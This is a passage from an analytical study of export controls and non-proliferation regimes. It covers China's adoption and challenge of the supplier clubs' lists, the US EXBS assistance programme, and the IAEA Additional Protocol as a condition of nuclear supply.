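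These explanations are all plausible, but the most important is probably that governments gain little by adhering. The guidelines and lists are free to download, and a government that copies them into law gets nearly everything the clubs offer outsiders. A government that also declares adherence promises to copy the next version too. Singapore and the Philippines have adopted the Australia Group's lists without declaring adherence. Chile announced in 2022 that it intended to adhere, but the group counted Albania and Montenegro, not Chile, as its first new adherents since 2015. Albania and Montenegro had another motive, because both hope to join the European Union, whose members all belong to the group.

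Brockmann proposes that the Australia Group spell out its benefits and point to research suggesting that states with comprehensive controls become more trusted partners in high-technology trade. This might help, but exporters and licensing officers presumably trust a country because of its controls, whether or not its foreign ministry has written to Australia to declare adherence. The exemption from American sanctions is a more concrete reward, but writing to the Missile Technology Control Regime's contact in Paris does not secure it, because American law requires an understanding with the United States.

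### The Hague Code of Conduct

The missile club also cannot claim to be carrying out a promise that most states have already made. Brockmann and colleagues point out that no treaty bans or limits the spread of missiles, whereas treaties do so for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Around 2000 the club's members drafted a separate set of principles on ballistic missiles, then opened the text to negotiation with other governments. The result was the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation, which any state may join. It began in November 2002 with 93 subscribing states and now has more than 140, over 70 per cent of the UN's membership.

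The code commits states to much less than the club's guidelines do. Subscribers promise restraint in developing, testing and deploying ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They also agree to notify one another before launching ballistic missiles or space rockets, and to submit a yearly declaration on their programmes. The code has no control list or licensing rules and does not cover cruise missiles or drones. A state without rockets can meet most of the commitments by reporting each year that it has none.

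The code imposes lighter duties than adherence does, but it also gives all subscribers the same standing, and states outside the club had a chance to argue over the text before it was final. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of lighter duties from the effect of equal status. But Singapore's choice to copy a strict list without adhering suggests that status matters a good deal.

The code's long list of subscribers also omits several of the states that matter most for missiles: China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. India subscribed in June 2016, a few weeks before it entered the missile club.

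## China adopts the clubs' lists and then challenges the clubs, 1991–2026

Of the four states that promised in the early 1990s to follow the missile guidelines, China worried the clubs' members most, because it sold missiles and reactors to buyers the members refused. Until the 1980s, China had denounced the NPT as discriminatory. Its arms factories then lost domestic orders and looked for customers abroad. By 1988 they had delivered missiles with a range of over 2,000 kilometres to Saudi Arabia.

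### The missile pledge

In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese state companies over missile sales to Pakistan, under the law Congress had passed seven months earlier. President George H. W. Bush also blocked exports of American satellites that Chinese rockets were due to launch. When his secretary of state, James Baker, visited Beijing that November, Chinese leaders told him they would observe the missile club's guidelines if Washington dropped the sanctions. The foreign minister put this in a letter in February 1992, and Washington lifted the sanctions in March. American law makes such bargains easy to strike. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the President can waive missile sanctions by certifying to Congress that a waiver is essential to national security.

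China's pledge was narrower than it seemed. China accepted the 1987 guidelines, which covered missiles able to carry nuclear weapons, but not the 1993 revision, which added missiles intended for chemical and biological weapons. In practice, it also treated the pledge as covering complete missiles, and did not control most of the engines, guidance parts and production machinery on the club's list.

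Even the rule on complete missiles was open to dispute. The M-11, the missile Pakistan wanted, flew about 280 kilometres with an 800-kilogram warhead, so Chinese officials could say it fell short of the club's 300-kilometre limit. But the club defined that limit for a 500-kilogram payload, and with that lighter load the M-11 could probably fly more than 300 kilometres.

The United States imposed sanctions again in August 1993 over M-11 missile components for Pakistan. To get them lifted, China agreed in October 1994 to judge a missile by the range and payload it was "inherently capable" of, and promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles that reached the club's limits for both. In 1998 China told President Clinton that it was studying whether to join the club. In November 2000 it promised not to help any country develop nuclear-capable ballistic missiles and to publish a control list,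 and the United States waived sanctions for past Chinese help to Pakistan and Iran. Ten months later the United States sanctioned another Chinese company over missile sales to Pakistan.

### Nuclear rules and the lists of 2002

China joined the NPT in March 1992 without a comparable inducement from the United States. France and South Africa had both announced in 1991 that they would join. If China had stayed out, it would soon have been the only one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty. Membership let China keep its weapons, but Article III(2) obliged it to require safeguards on its nuclear exports.

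China had no detailed law for controlling nuclear exports. In the mid-1990s, a Chinese state company sold about 5,000 ring magnets, which are bearing parts for uranium centrifuges, to a Pakistani laboratory that inspectors could not enter. After the sale became public, the United States considered sanctions but decided against them in May 1996, when China promised not to assist nuclear facilities outside international safeguards.

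China issued nuclear export regulations in September 1997 and joined the Zangger Committee in October. Later that month, President Jiang Zemin met Clinton in Washington, and Clinton agreed to implement a nuclear cooperation agreement that the two countries had signed in 1985. American companies could not sell reactors to China until a president certified that China was not helping others to acquire nuclear weapons.

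The 1997 regulations required safeguards on whatever China supplied but did not require the buyer to accept full-scope safeguards. This was enough for the Zangger Committee but not for the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and China was not yet willing to give up nuclear trade with Pakistan. Still, in June 1998 China issued rules on dual-use nuclear goods that followed the group's list, six years before it joined.

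China published its remaining lists within about two months in 2002. The missile regulations came out in August, just before a senior American diplomat arrived in Beijing, and the chemical and biological regulations in October, shortly before Jiang visited President George W. Bush in Texas. The lists closely followed those of the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Australia Group, though China belonged to neither. The regulations also included catch-all controls.

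China applied to the Nuclear Suppliers Group in January 2004, and the members admitted it at the end of May. Earlier that month, China had signed the contract for a second reactor at Chashma in Pakistan, early enough to qualify for the group's exemption for existing contracts.

China asked to join the missile club in 2004, but the members could not agree on its application at their meeting in Seoul that October. American officials said that Chinese companies were still selling missile technology to Iran and other buyers. China has remained outside since, and India can block its entry, just as China can block India's entry to the nuclear club.

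### Pressure, standing and self-interest

Evan Medeiros, a political scientist who later advised President Obama on Asia, gave American diplomacy much of the credit in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007). The record on missiles supports him. China's pledges of 1992, 1994 and 2000 all came with relief from sanctions, and the United States found new violations within about a year and a half of the first pledge and within a year of the third. This is the pattern we would expect from coercion. The nuclear rules of 1997 look more like a trade, since China got access to American reactors in return.

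American pressure is a poorer explanation for China's joining the NPT, which better fits the argument of Alastair Iain Johnston's *Social States* (2008). Johnston studied how taking part in international institutions changed Chinese policy between 1980 and 2000, a process political scientists call socialisation. One of his main cases was the treaty banning nuclear tests, which China signed in 1996. Because the treaty limited China's own arsenal and nobody paid China to sign, Johnston concluded that it had acted partly to protect its standing and avoid isolation. He also described how disarmament talks in Geneva had created China's first group of arms-control specialists, who probably made it easier to write the later lists. But Johnston was mostly explaining conduct in negotiations, and his argument is hard to test on export controls because American rewards were on offer during the same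 years.

China also had its own commercial and security reasons for adopting the lists. It wanted foreign reactors, satellites and machine tools, and sellers of such goods look at the buyer's export controls. In the winter of 2003–04, Libya handed over drawings of a nuclear warhead that China had designed in the 1960s. The drawings had apparently reached Libya through Abdul Qadeer Khan's network, presumably from Pakistan, which China had helped two decades earlier. The discovery came too late to explain the lists of 2002, but it illustrated the danger to China of letting its technology spread.

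American pressure explains the timing of most of these steps better than either alternative, but it does not explain why China kept the lists, and later expanded them, after relations with Washington had worsened and the rewards had ended. By then Chinese companies were major exporters of advanced goods, and the government had found other uses for a licensing system.

Enforcement lagged well behind the law. The Ministry of Commerce announced penalties against two companies in 2004, the first public case under China's missile rules. Medeiros judged enforcement the weakest part of the Chinese system in *Chasing the Dragon* (2005), a study for the research organisation RAND. New York prosecutors in 2009 and US federal prosecutors in 2014 charged Li Fangwei, a Chinese metals trader, over business with Iran that he allegedly hid behind front companies. China announced no prosecution of its own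 in response. In 2023 and 2024 the United States sanctioned several more Chinese suppliers, accusing them of helping Pakistan's ballistic missile programme.

Most of this evidence comes from the American government, which has its own disputes with China and can impose sanctions without proving its case in court. But the accusations span three decades and have involved Pakistan from the start. China has licensing officers and a capable customs service, so its system is more than paper adoption. Enforcement has probably been weak because the government has often not wanted to punish sales to friendly states, or has not thought small traders worth pursuing.

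### The law of 2020 and the regulations of 2024

China had controlled exports through separate decrees for each type of weapon. The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, put these controls under one statute covering dual-use items, arms, nuclear goods and anything else that affects national security or China's international obligations. Regulations on dual-use items followed in December 2024, replacing four older sets of rules on nuclear dual-use, missile, biological and chemical goods. The government also published an accompanying unified control list, which sorts about 700 items into ten fields and five types, much as the European Union's list does.

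Suppose a Chinese company wants to sell a listed machine for winding carbon fibre, which can make gas tanks or rocket casings, to a factory in Malaysia. The company must apply to the Ministry of Commerce for a licence and submit documents on the end user and the intended use. The factory must promise not to change the use or pass the machine on without permission. If the factory breaks this promise, the ministry can put it on a list of restricted buyers and stop Chinese exporters from dealing with it. Even an unlisted machine needs a licence if the company knows, should know or has heard from the government that the sale may serve a weapons programme or terrorism. Nearly all of these rules resemble those for the British company with the fermenter.

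Other parts of the Chinese system have little to do with the clubs:

- The catch-all control also applies to unlisted goods that may endanger China's "national security and interests", a far wider test than a link to weapons. The government can also control an unlisted item temporarily, for up to two years at a time.
- The 2024 regulations allow the ministry to require licences for trade between two foreign countries. This can apply to specified Chinese goods, to foreign products that contain them, and to foreign products made with specified Chinese technology. The United States has long claimed similar powers over goods with American content.
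- Article 48 of the 2020 law allows China to take "reciprocal measures" against any country that abuses export controls in a way that harms China's security or interests.

None of the clubs' guidelines contain anything like Article 48, which allows a restriction simply because another government imposed one first. Under the guidelines, governments consider whether a sale might help someone build a weapon.

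### Rare earths

China used these powers most visibly on rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Some go into the strong magnets that electric cars, wind turbines and missiles need. China refines over 90 per cent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's newsletter article *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

In April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths. In October it added five more, along with processing equipment and some battery materials. Under the October rules, China also claimed authority over foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the value, as Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* reported. Another provision extended restrictions on a named company to its affiliates. The law firm Jones Day (2025) compared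 this provision's effect to that of a new American rule.

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October 2025. According to the White House, China agreed to pause the sweeping controls in exchange for an American rollback of curbs on Chinese companies (Fortune, 2025). China then suspended the October measures until 10 November 2026. The day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it to 10 January 2027, according to *China*, an entry in Global Trade Alert's database of trade measures.

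The pause never covered the April licensing rules for seven rare earths, which were still in force at the start of December 2026. Separately, in December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. It has suspended that ban until 27 January 2027, but exporters still need licences, and China still forbids dual-use exports to the American military (VOA, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026).

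China gives security reasons for these controls. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told the state newspaper Global Times, in *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), that they safeguard national security and help prevent instability. The claim has some substance, because the magnets are used in weapons. But Zhou also described the latest suspension as a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in trade talks. China would have had little reason to suspend the October controls for a tariff deal if their main purpose had been to keep magnets out of foreign missiles. The clubs also do not list these metals in their own right, and the licensing rules affect buyers outside the trade dispute. The European Parliament's *China's rare-earth export restrictions* (2025) notes that they hurt the European Union's digital, green and defence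 industries.

The same test is awkward for Washington, which suspended its own rule on the subsidiaries of sanctioned Chinese firms as part of the bargain. Both governments used measures they had justified on security grounds to bargain over trade. FDD's *China Pauses Some Rare Earth Export Curbs While Retaining Levers of Control* (2025), from a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, warned that Beijing had kept its most potent means of pressure. That seems correct, because a two-month extension leaves buyers unsure what they can order for the spring, which gives leverage to whoever can end the uncertainty.

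The rare-earth case also shows that China can enforce a licensing system against its own exporters when it wants to. But withholding a licence from a known mining company is much simpler than catching a trader who mislabels missile parts.

### The resolutions on peaceful uses

While building this system at home, China took the old complaint about the clubs to the United Nations General Assembly. It has submitted four non-binding resolutions on "Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security". They are based on the right to peaceful technology in Article IV of the NPT and on similar clauses in the chemical and biological weapons treaties. They reaffirm that non-proliferation measures should not limit this right and express concern about "undue" restrictions on developing countries.

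Maletta and colleagues give the votes on the first three:

| Year | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 |
| 2022 | 94 | 53 | 28 |
| 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 |

The number of votes against China's resolution did not change between 2021 and 2024. Votes in favor rose by 27 while abstentions fell by only eight, so most of the net gain came from states that had not voted in 2021. China sought this support at a summit in Beijing in September 2024, where 53 African countries signed a declaration that committed them to support the resolution.

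Several supporters belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group or follow its guidelines. Group members Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and South Africa voted for all three resolutions, as did Jordan, Namibia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates, four of the group's six adherents. India abstained. Brazil abstained in 2022 but voted in favour in 2024, around the end of its term as the group's chair, while Argentina moved from abstaining to voting against. The supporters evidently see no contradiction between applying the guidelines and objecting to how a few exporters write them.

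China argues that the clubs choose their own members and then write rules that affect everyone. In 2022 it called for a "universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory" framework negotiated in the General Assembly, and for a UN working group or expert group on the subject. That year's resolution stated that the clubs should be open to participation by all states. By 2024 China had dropped the call for a new framework and asked that developing countries be guaranteed a part in making the rules. The 2024 resolution asked only that the clubs be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates", but its language on restrictions was harsher. The earlier texts had said that undue restrictions "persist", and the new one said that they were increasing and included unilateral measures that violate international law.

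Other governments had their own grievances. In views submitted to the UN secretary-general in 2022, Egypt repeated the objection to requiring the Additional Protocol, and Saudi Arabia opposed agreements outside the NPT that obstruct access to technology. Cuba and Iran used the debates to attack American and European sanctions. Disputes over vaccine access during the Covid-19 pandemic had also intensified the argument about biological technology.

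Club members at first answered that export controls build the trust that high-technology trade requires. Some evidence supports this. Maletta and colleagues cite studies of trade data which found that states with export controls traded more high-technology and dual-use goods. They also cite officials in countries with new control systems who reported an increase in such trade. But the studies found a correlation and don't show which came first, because a state that trades more of these goods also has more reason to write controls.

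By 2024 club members were more willing to accuse China directly. They said China was really complaining about American limits on sales of chips and chip-making machines, which are not part of any club's agreed policy towards China. They also argued that the real threat to export controls was China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian companies share technology with the armed forces. They were probably right about China's motive, but their argument doesn't address the objections of Egypt and Brazil, which are older than the chip controls.

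Maletta and colleagues offer a more practical defence. The nuclear club reviews its lists every year, which takes technical work that few governments could do alone. A UN body would presumably also decide by consensus, but with far more states at the table, and would struggle to keep up with technology. This is a good reason to let a small group draft the lists, but a weaker one for denying outsiders any formal say, since a club could consult non-members on a draft and still make the final decision itself.

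China's own conduct also weakens its case. Its insistence on NPT membership for India is hard to reconcile with its call for clubs open to all. In December 2022, the month the Assembly adopted the second resolution, China began a dispute at the World Trade Organization over the American chip controls, but three years later it was claiming control over foreign products containing Chinese rare earths.

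Despite this, the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the fourth version of China's resolution on 31 October 2026, Beijing time, as Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026) reported from a foreign ministry briefing. The resolution urges states to avoid restrictive measures that conflict with their international obligations and to strengthen the role of the United Nations.

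## The United States pays for other states' export controls, 1992–2026

American sanctions could work on China because its government could restrain its exporters when it chose to. Most of the states that emerged from the Soviet Union in December 1991 had no means of restraining theirs. Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Belarus had Soviet nuclear warheads on their territory, and several of the new states had missile factories, weapons laboratories or stocks of uranium. But Moscow had run all foreign trade, so the new governments had no export control laws and hardly any officials who had handled an export licence. The United States offered to help them write the laws and train the officials.

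US aid was piecemeal at first. In May 2002 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that six federal agencies had spent about $86 million over ten years helping some 30 countries stop the smuggling of nuclear and other weapons materials. That averages less than $300,000 per country per year, and it paid for radiation detectors at border crossings as well as export controls. The State Department chaired a group meant to coordinate the agencies, but GAO found that they did not coordinate effectively and had no government-wide plan.

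The State Department's own part of this work became the Export Control and Related Border Security (EXBS) programme. Its funding grew from $3 million in fiscal year 1998 to about $40 million in 2008, according to the State Department's 2008 fact sheet *The EXBS Program*. By then it was funding work in more than 50 countries and had over 20 advisers in American embassies. It had started with Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan, where the weapons materials were. It then expanded to countries along likely smuggling routes, in regions such as the Balkans and the Caucasus, and later to the big transit ports of the Middle East and South-East Asia.

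The budget seems to have grown little since 2008. A spending approval from 2022 or later, published in OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs*, raised the amount available to EXBS from $18.6 million to $41.0 million. If $41.0 million was the full year's budget, inflation since 2008 has cut what the programme can buy by a quarter or more.

### What a partner country receives

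EXBS officials choose countries that make, supply or tranship dangerous goods, have weak controls, and seem unlikely to fix them without help. They survey the gaps in each country's system, rank them, and assign activities to each. The White House budget office described this process in *Export Control Assistance*, a 2004 review that it later updated. Planners also came to consider how much aid a country could absorb, which matters when a licensing office has only a few staff.

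A partner state usually needs a law first. American lawyers help its ministries draft a statute, regulations and a control list, and the "international standards" they work from are largely those of the supplier clubs. The programme then offers Tracker, software for processing licence applications that lets officials in different ministries work on the same case. Customs officers are trained in "commodity identification", so that they can tell whether an "industrial pump" on a cargo document is a type on the control list. Investigators and prosecutors get help building cases, and exporters get software and training to check their own sales. By December 2008 the State Department was offering nearly 100 kinds of activity and had worked with more than 60 countries.

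Other American agencies, companies and non-profit groups do much of the teaching. One of the non-profits, CRDF Global, assembled 24 experts for a two-year award of $2.25 million. That comes to less than $50,000 per expert per year, so they presumably work with the partner's officials only on short visits.

EXBS also donates equipment such as X-ray vans, cargo scanners, vehicles and radios. The State Department's fact sheet lists seizures of stolen radioactive material and large seizures of narcotics among the results. A scanner that can find a missile component can also find drugs and undeclared goods on which customs duty is owed, which helps explain why governments with little interest in centrifuge parts accept the aid.

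The United States pays much of the initial cost of a rule that the partner may already have been willing to adopt, or at least did not mind adopting, so this help doesn't fit neatly under coercion, competition, learning or emulation. The training may also encourage emulation, because a generation of officials learns to see the clubs' lists as the normal way to control exports.

### Kazakhstan, from no law to a seat in the nuclear club

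Kazakhstan inherited over a thousand nuclear warheads and a large reactor-fuel plant from the Soviet Union. In December 1993 it signed an agreement for US help with export controls, one of several agreements on dismantling what the Soviet military had left behind. The next year American teams flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from the fuel plant to Tennessee. Kazakhstan passed its first export control law in 1996, joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2002, and replaced the law with a broader one in 2007.

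Kazakhstan went from having no export control law to helping write the nuclear club's rules in just over a decade, which is about the best result anyone could have hoped for from the programme. American money was only part of the reason. Kazakhstan is a major uranium producer and wanted foreign customers and investors, so it also had commercial reasons to look reliable.

Kazakhstan's controls on missile technology are less convincing. After paying for years to improve the country's export control system, the United States opposed its entry to the missile club because of weaknesses in that system. The opposition is unusually good evidence of those weaknesses, because American officials had good reason to present an early partner as a success.

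Geography also limits what training can do, because a well-trained customs officer can't stop a listed item at a border where nobody inspects cargo. Kazakhstan formed a customs union with Russia and Belarus, and since 2011 there have been no routine customs checks on its long border with Russia. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments complained that sanctioned electronics were reaching Russia through Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan never agreed to those sanctions, so the traffic does not prove that it broke its own export control law.

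### What evaluators measured

The White House budget office gave EXBS its highest rating, "Effective", in 2004. GAO had criticised the wider American effort two years earlier, but the two reviews differed in scope and evidence, so comparing them does not show whether the programme had improved. GAO examined all six agencies and sent staff to four countries. The budget office relied heavily on the State Department's own plans and reports, and on assessments of partner countries by the University of Georgia's Center for International Trade and Security.

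The budget office set the programme two main targets. One was to cut the time it took to deliver training and equipment, and EXBS later stopped tracking this. The other was the number of countries whose controls met international standards in the eyes of an outside assessor. Such countries "graduated" and received no more aid. *Export Control Assistance* names twelve:

| Fiscal year | Graduates |
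|---|---|
| 2004 | Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland |
| 2005 | Bulgaria, Romania |
| 2006 | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia |
| 2007 | Cyprus, Malta, Slovakia |

These are the twelve countries that joined the European Union in 2004 and 2007. Candidates had to adopt the Union's law, including its common rules on dual-use exports, and for most of them membership was a much stronger incentive than American scanners. EXBS may well have helped them do the work faster and better. But only countries about to join the Union had graduated by then, although the budget office reported substantial progress in several others, including Ukraine, Jordan, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates.

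The graduates' experience also doesn't show what happens when outside payment stops, because European law still required these countries to license dual-use exports after the American aid ended. A fair test would need a country that lost the aid and had no comparable obligation to keep its controls working.

The State Department's inspector general examined the programme's management in April 2015 and was much less impressed. According to the summary in its *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2015), headquarters staff had not adequately overseen the money spent in certain countries and could not demonstrate that awards had achieved their purposes. The auditors also recommended that advisers check how partners were using donated equipment, as policy already required, which suggests that some advisers had not been doing so. The inspector general has since closed that recommendation as implemented.

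Eleven years after the White House gave the training top marks, poor record-keeping in Washington left the State Department in a weak position to prove that the training had worked. It may still have succeeded in Tbilisi or Amman.

### Whether the aid produces paper adoption

A sceptic would expect this kind of aid to produce laws and little else, because a government can accept a draft statute and a scanner, and send officials to a conference, without ever refusing an export licence.

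In the programme's defence, EXBS puts much of its effort into licensing, customs work and prosecution as well as lawmaking. Its managers told the White House reviewers that they recommended withholding or redirecting money when a government showed little commitment. Defenders could also argue that a law has to come first, because customs officers can't seize goods that are legal to export.

The help consists mostly of American expertise and equipment, and partner countries have to keep paying their own licensing officers. In January 2026, for example, the bureau that runs EXBS had $13.3 million in active awards in Mexico, for EXBS and other projects. About $9 million of this was in agreements with other US government agencies, according to the State Department OIG's *Evaluation of Fraud Risks* (2026). Paying American agencies to train Mexican officials may be sensible, but it doesn't fund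 Mexico's enforcement after the training ends.

Malaysia, where the Khan network had its centrifuge parts made, is a harder test than the European graduates because it had no prospect of joining a larger union. The network's shipment came to light in 2003, but Malaysia's lower house did not pass the Strategic Trade Act until April 2010, a few days before the prime minister met President Obama at a nuclear summit in Washington. The act took effect in 2011, with a control list modelled on the European Union's. The timing suggests that the government cared more about its standing in Washington than about technical help with drafting the law.

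Malaysia did use the act in July 2025, when it required permits for exports of American-made AI chips. The United States was pressing Malaysia at the time over chips that might be passing through to China. Malaysian officials evidently could apply the law when they had a strong reason to, but it is harder to know how carefully they treat an ordinary shipment of machine tools that no US official has asked about.

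In June 2026 the State Department invited bids for a project in Malaysia, the Philippines and Cambodia, warning that "weak or incomplete" controls on exports and foreign investment could let dual-use goods slip through. The Philippines has had a strategic trade law since 2015. The department has a reason to stress the need for a project it wants to fund, and the weakness may lie more in investment screening than in export licensing. Still, Malaysia's inclusion suggests that its system is not fully reliable even after fifteen years.

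On this evidence, the programme produces more than "paper adoption", at least in Kazakhstan and Malaysia. The aid has probably done more to speed up lawmaking than to improve enforcement. Where enforcement improved, the government usually had another reason to want it, such as EU membership, uranium sales or good relations with Washington.

### The freeze of 2025 and the programme in 2026

Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought new funding. Between February and December 2022, the bureau then in charge of EXBS handled more than $82 million in aid for Ukraine and its neighbours (State Department OIG 2024). That was about twice the EXBS budget for 2008, although the aid also paid for protection against chemical, biological and nuclear hazards.

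On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development aid while officials reviewed it. Four days later the State Department sent a memo ordering groups abroad that depended on American funding to stop work, and New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that they would probably have to furlough or lay off staff. The department also paused most security assistance, though Secretary of State Marco Rubio let some programmes resume, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Assistance Review* (2025). The Export Control and Related Border Security (EXBS) programme was security assistance, so much of its work very probably stopped. It is unclear how long the work stopped or which partners lost training they had expected.

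Similar programmes give some idea of the damage. Current and former Justice Department staff who had worked with foreign police and prosecutors told Bloomberg Government that local employees who lost their jobs in the freeze would be hard to rehire. The Better World Campaign, which lobbies for American funding of the United Nations, said the order had halted a UN training programme for customs officers at the Mexican port of Manzanillo. EXBS depends on the same kind of personal contact, so although a partner's export control law survives a pause, its customs officers may lose the adviser they used to ring about a suspicious shipment.

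During 2025 the State Department also merged its nonproliferation and arms control bureaus into the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation, which now houses EXBS. The programme was operating again by 2026, with a small office in the embassy in Mexico City. But staff in Washington managed its Mexican awards, and the embassy team had no formal duty to monitor them. In June 2026 the State Department OIG found that the bureau monitored its projects in Mexico but had never assessed the risk of fraud across them. Bureau officials answered that they worked with a few trusted partners and mostly provided training, which is harder to steal than equipment. They agreed that they needed a broader assessment and planned to develop one.

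The programme's purpose is also widening. The State Department's June 2026 call for bids, *EXBS Legal & Regulatory Support* (2026), offers one award of $2.44 million. Besides the work in Malaysia, the Philippines and Cambodia, it covers Taiwan, where the department wants to stop smuggling networks from obtaining advanced technology through gaps in supply-chain, financial and shipping controls. It also covers screening foreign investment and protecting critical minerals, neither of which is in the four clubs' guidelines. EXBS has therefore begun to spread American priorities along with the clubs' rules. Governments that trade heavily with both the United States and China, as Malaysia's does, may find those priorities harder to accept than help with a list of centrifuge parts.

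## The Additional Protocol becomes a condition of nuclear supply, 1997–2026

Aid like the EXBS programme helps governments that are already willing to adopt controls. Governments whose companies sell reactors and uranium can press harder, because they can refuse the sale. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply, but around the same time Iraq and North Korea showed how much such safeguards could miss.

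Before the Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared, in the buildings it had declared. After the war, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found that Iraqi scientists had also been working on uranium enrichment in other buildings, some on the same site. More careful checks on the declared material would probably not have exposed this secret work, because most of it did not use that material.

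North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the agency's analysis of samples pointed to several occasions. When the IAEA asked to inspect two sites that seemed to hold waste from the undeclared work, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT. In this case inspectors had noticed a problem, but they could pursue it only by demanding a "special inspection", which amounts to an accusation. The Carnegie Endowment analyst Hibbs (2010), in *Nuclear Suppliers Group and the IAEA Additional Protocol*, traces the protocol to both episodes.

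### What inspectors gain

The IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997, a template for an agreement that a state adds to its existing safeguards agreement.

A workshop that makes rotors for uranium centrifuges contains no uranium, so a state with only full-scope safeguards can leave it out of its declarations. Under the protocol, the state must declare the workshop and the scale of its output. It must also declare its uranium mines, fuel research that involves no nuclear material, the use of each building on a nuclear site, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years.

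Inspectors can visit the workshop at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for buildings on a nuclear site where they are already working. They wipe surfaces with cloths and send them to laboratories, which can find specks of enriched uranium too small to see. If someone has tested the rotors with uranium, the specks may reveal it. The protocol also lets the IAEA ask for access to places that the state never declared, which the Arms Control Association (2026) treats as a key provision. Inspectors may also take samples across a whole region, but only after the IAEA's board has approved the method.

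The protocol also requires states that adopt it, including those outside the suppliers' club, to report their exports of certain nuclear equipment to the IAEA. Its list of that equipment closely follows the club's trigger list as it stood in the 1990s. To report these exports reliably, a government needs a way of knowing about them, which usually means export controls.

### Suppliers that ask for the protocol

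No treaty obliges a state to accept the protocol. The draft final document of the NPT's 2022 review conference called accepting it "the sovereign decision of any State", according to Hiroshima for Peace, and the conference did not adopt the draft. By then, several suppliers had tried to get states to accept the protocol anyway by making it a condition of trade.

In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that every state importing items for a civil nuclear programme should need an Additional Protocol. Australia, one of the largest uranium exporters, announced in 2005 that it would sell uranium to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if that state had a protocol. By 2010 Australia, Canada and eight other countries in the Vienna Group of Ten, which works together on nuclear trade and security, were asking all suppliers to make a protocol a condition of supply. In July 2009 the G8 states, including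 Canada and Japan, took the narrower position that buyers of the most sensitive technology should have a protocol. According to Hibbs, they began to follow a draft rule on such sales before the Nuclear Suppliers Group had agreed to it.

In the United States, companies can export reactors and fuel only to countries that have a "123 agreement", named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. The section requires full-scope safeguards of non-nuclear-weapon states but does not mention the protocol. American negotiators usually asked for the protocol anyway, with exceptions for Argentina and Brazil in the late 1990s and later for India. A defence act for 2020 requires the president to send Congress a report justifying the omission if a new agreement leaves the protocol out.

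The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the clearest case of a country accepting the protocol in order to buy nuclear technology. It signed one in April 2009, a few weeks before it signed its agreement with the United States. It then ordered four South Korean reactors that contained American technology, and brought the protocol into force in December 2010. The UAE also promised the United States that it would never enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel, a combination that members of Congress now call the "gold standard".

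The UAE had already promised both the protocol and no enrichment in a nuclear policy it published in 2008, so pressure from Washington alone does not explain these terms. The UAE wanted reactors quickly, in a region where suppliers were nervous, and it seems to have worked out what they would ask for and offered it first. A supply condition can clearly also work when buyers anticipate it, but the effect is harder to prove because there may be no recorded demand.

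### The rule on enrichment and reprocessing

Enrichment and reprocessing plants can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. The club's 1978 guidelines asked members to "exercise restraint" in selling them but did not define restraint. After the Khan network was exposed, Bush urged the club to ban sales to any country that did not already have the technology. Virtually every other member objected, according to *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (Hibbs, 2011), and the United States gave up the idea in 2008. The members then drafted criteria that a buyer would have to meet, one of which was having an Additional Protocol.

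Argentina and Brazil, both members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, had refused to sign an Additional Protocol. They have inspected each other's nuclear plants since the early 1990s through a joint agency, ABACC. The group's 2008 draft therefore accepted, in place of the protocol, a "regional arrangement" that the IAEA had approved and that served the same objective. Some members and IAEA officials disliked this, with good reason. ABACC's agreement with the IAEA resembles an ordinary safeguards agreement and gives inspectors none of the protocol's rights to look for undeclared nuclear work.

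South Africa, which has had a protocol since 2002, argued that suppliers should not require the protocol because states accept it voluntarily. Türkiye objected to other criteria in the draft, which told suppliers to weigh "general conditions of stability and security" and to judge whether the buyer had a credible reason to want the technology. Turkish officials feared that suppliers would class their country as part of the Middle East and refuse it on those grounds. At the club's meeting in June 2010, Türkiye went further and opposed any restriction beyond those in the NPT.

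Türkiye withdrew its objections in 2011 after the other members deleted the criteria it opposed. It gained little in substance, because the final text still lets suppliers consider any relevant factor "at their national discretion". South Africa was the last to consent, at the club's meeting in the Netherlands that June.

Under paragraph 6(c) of the new guidelines, suppliers should authorise transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology only when the buyer has brought into force full-scope safeguards and an Additional Protocol. Until then, a buyer can also qualify by "implementing appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA". These may include "a regional accounting and control arrangement for nuclear materials" that the IAEA's board has approved.

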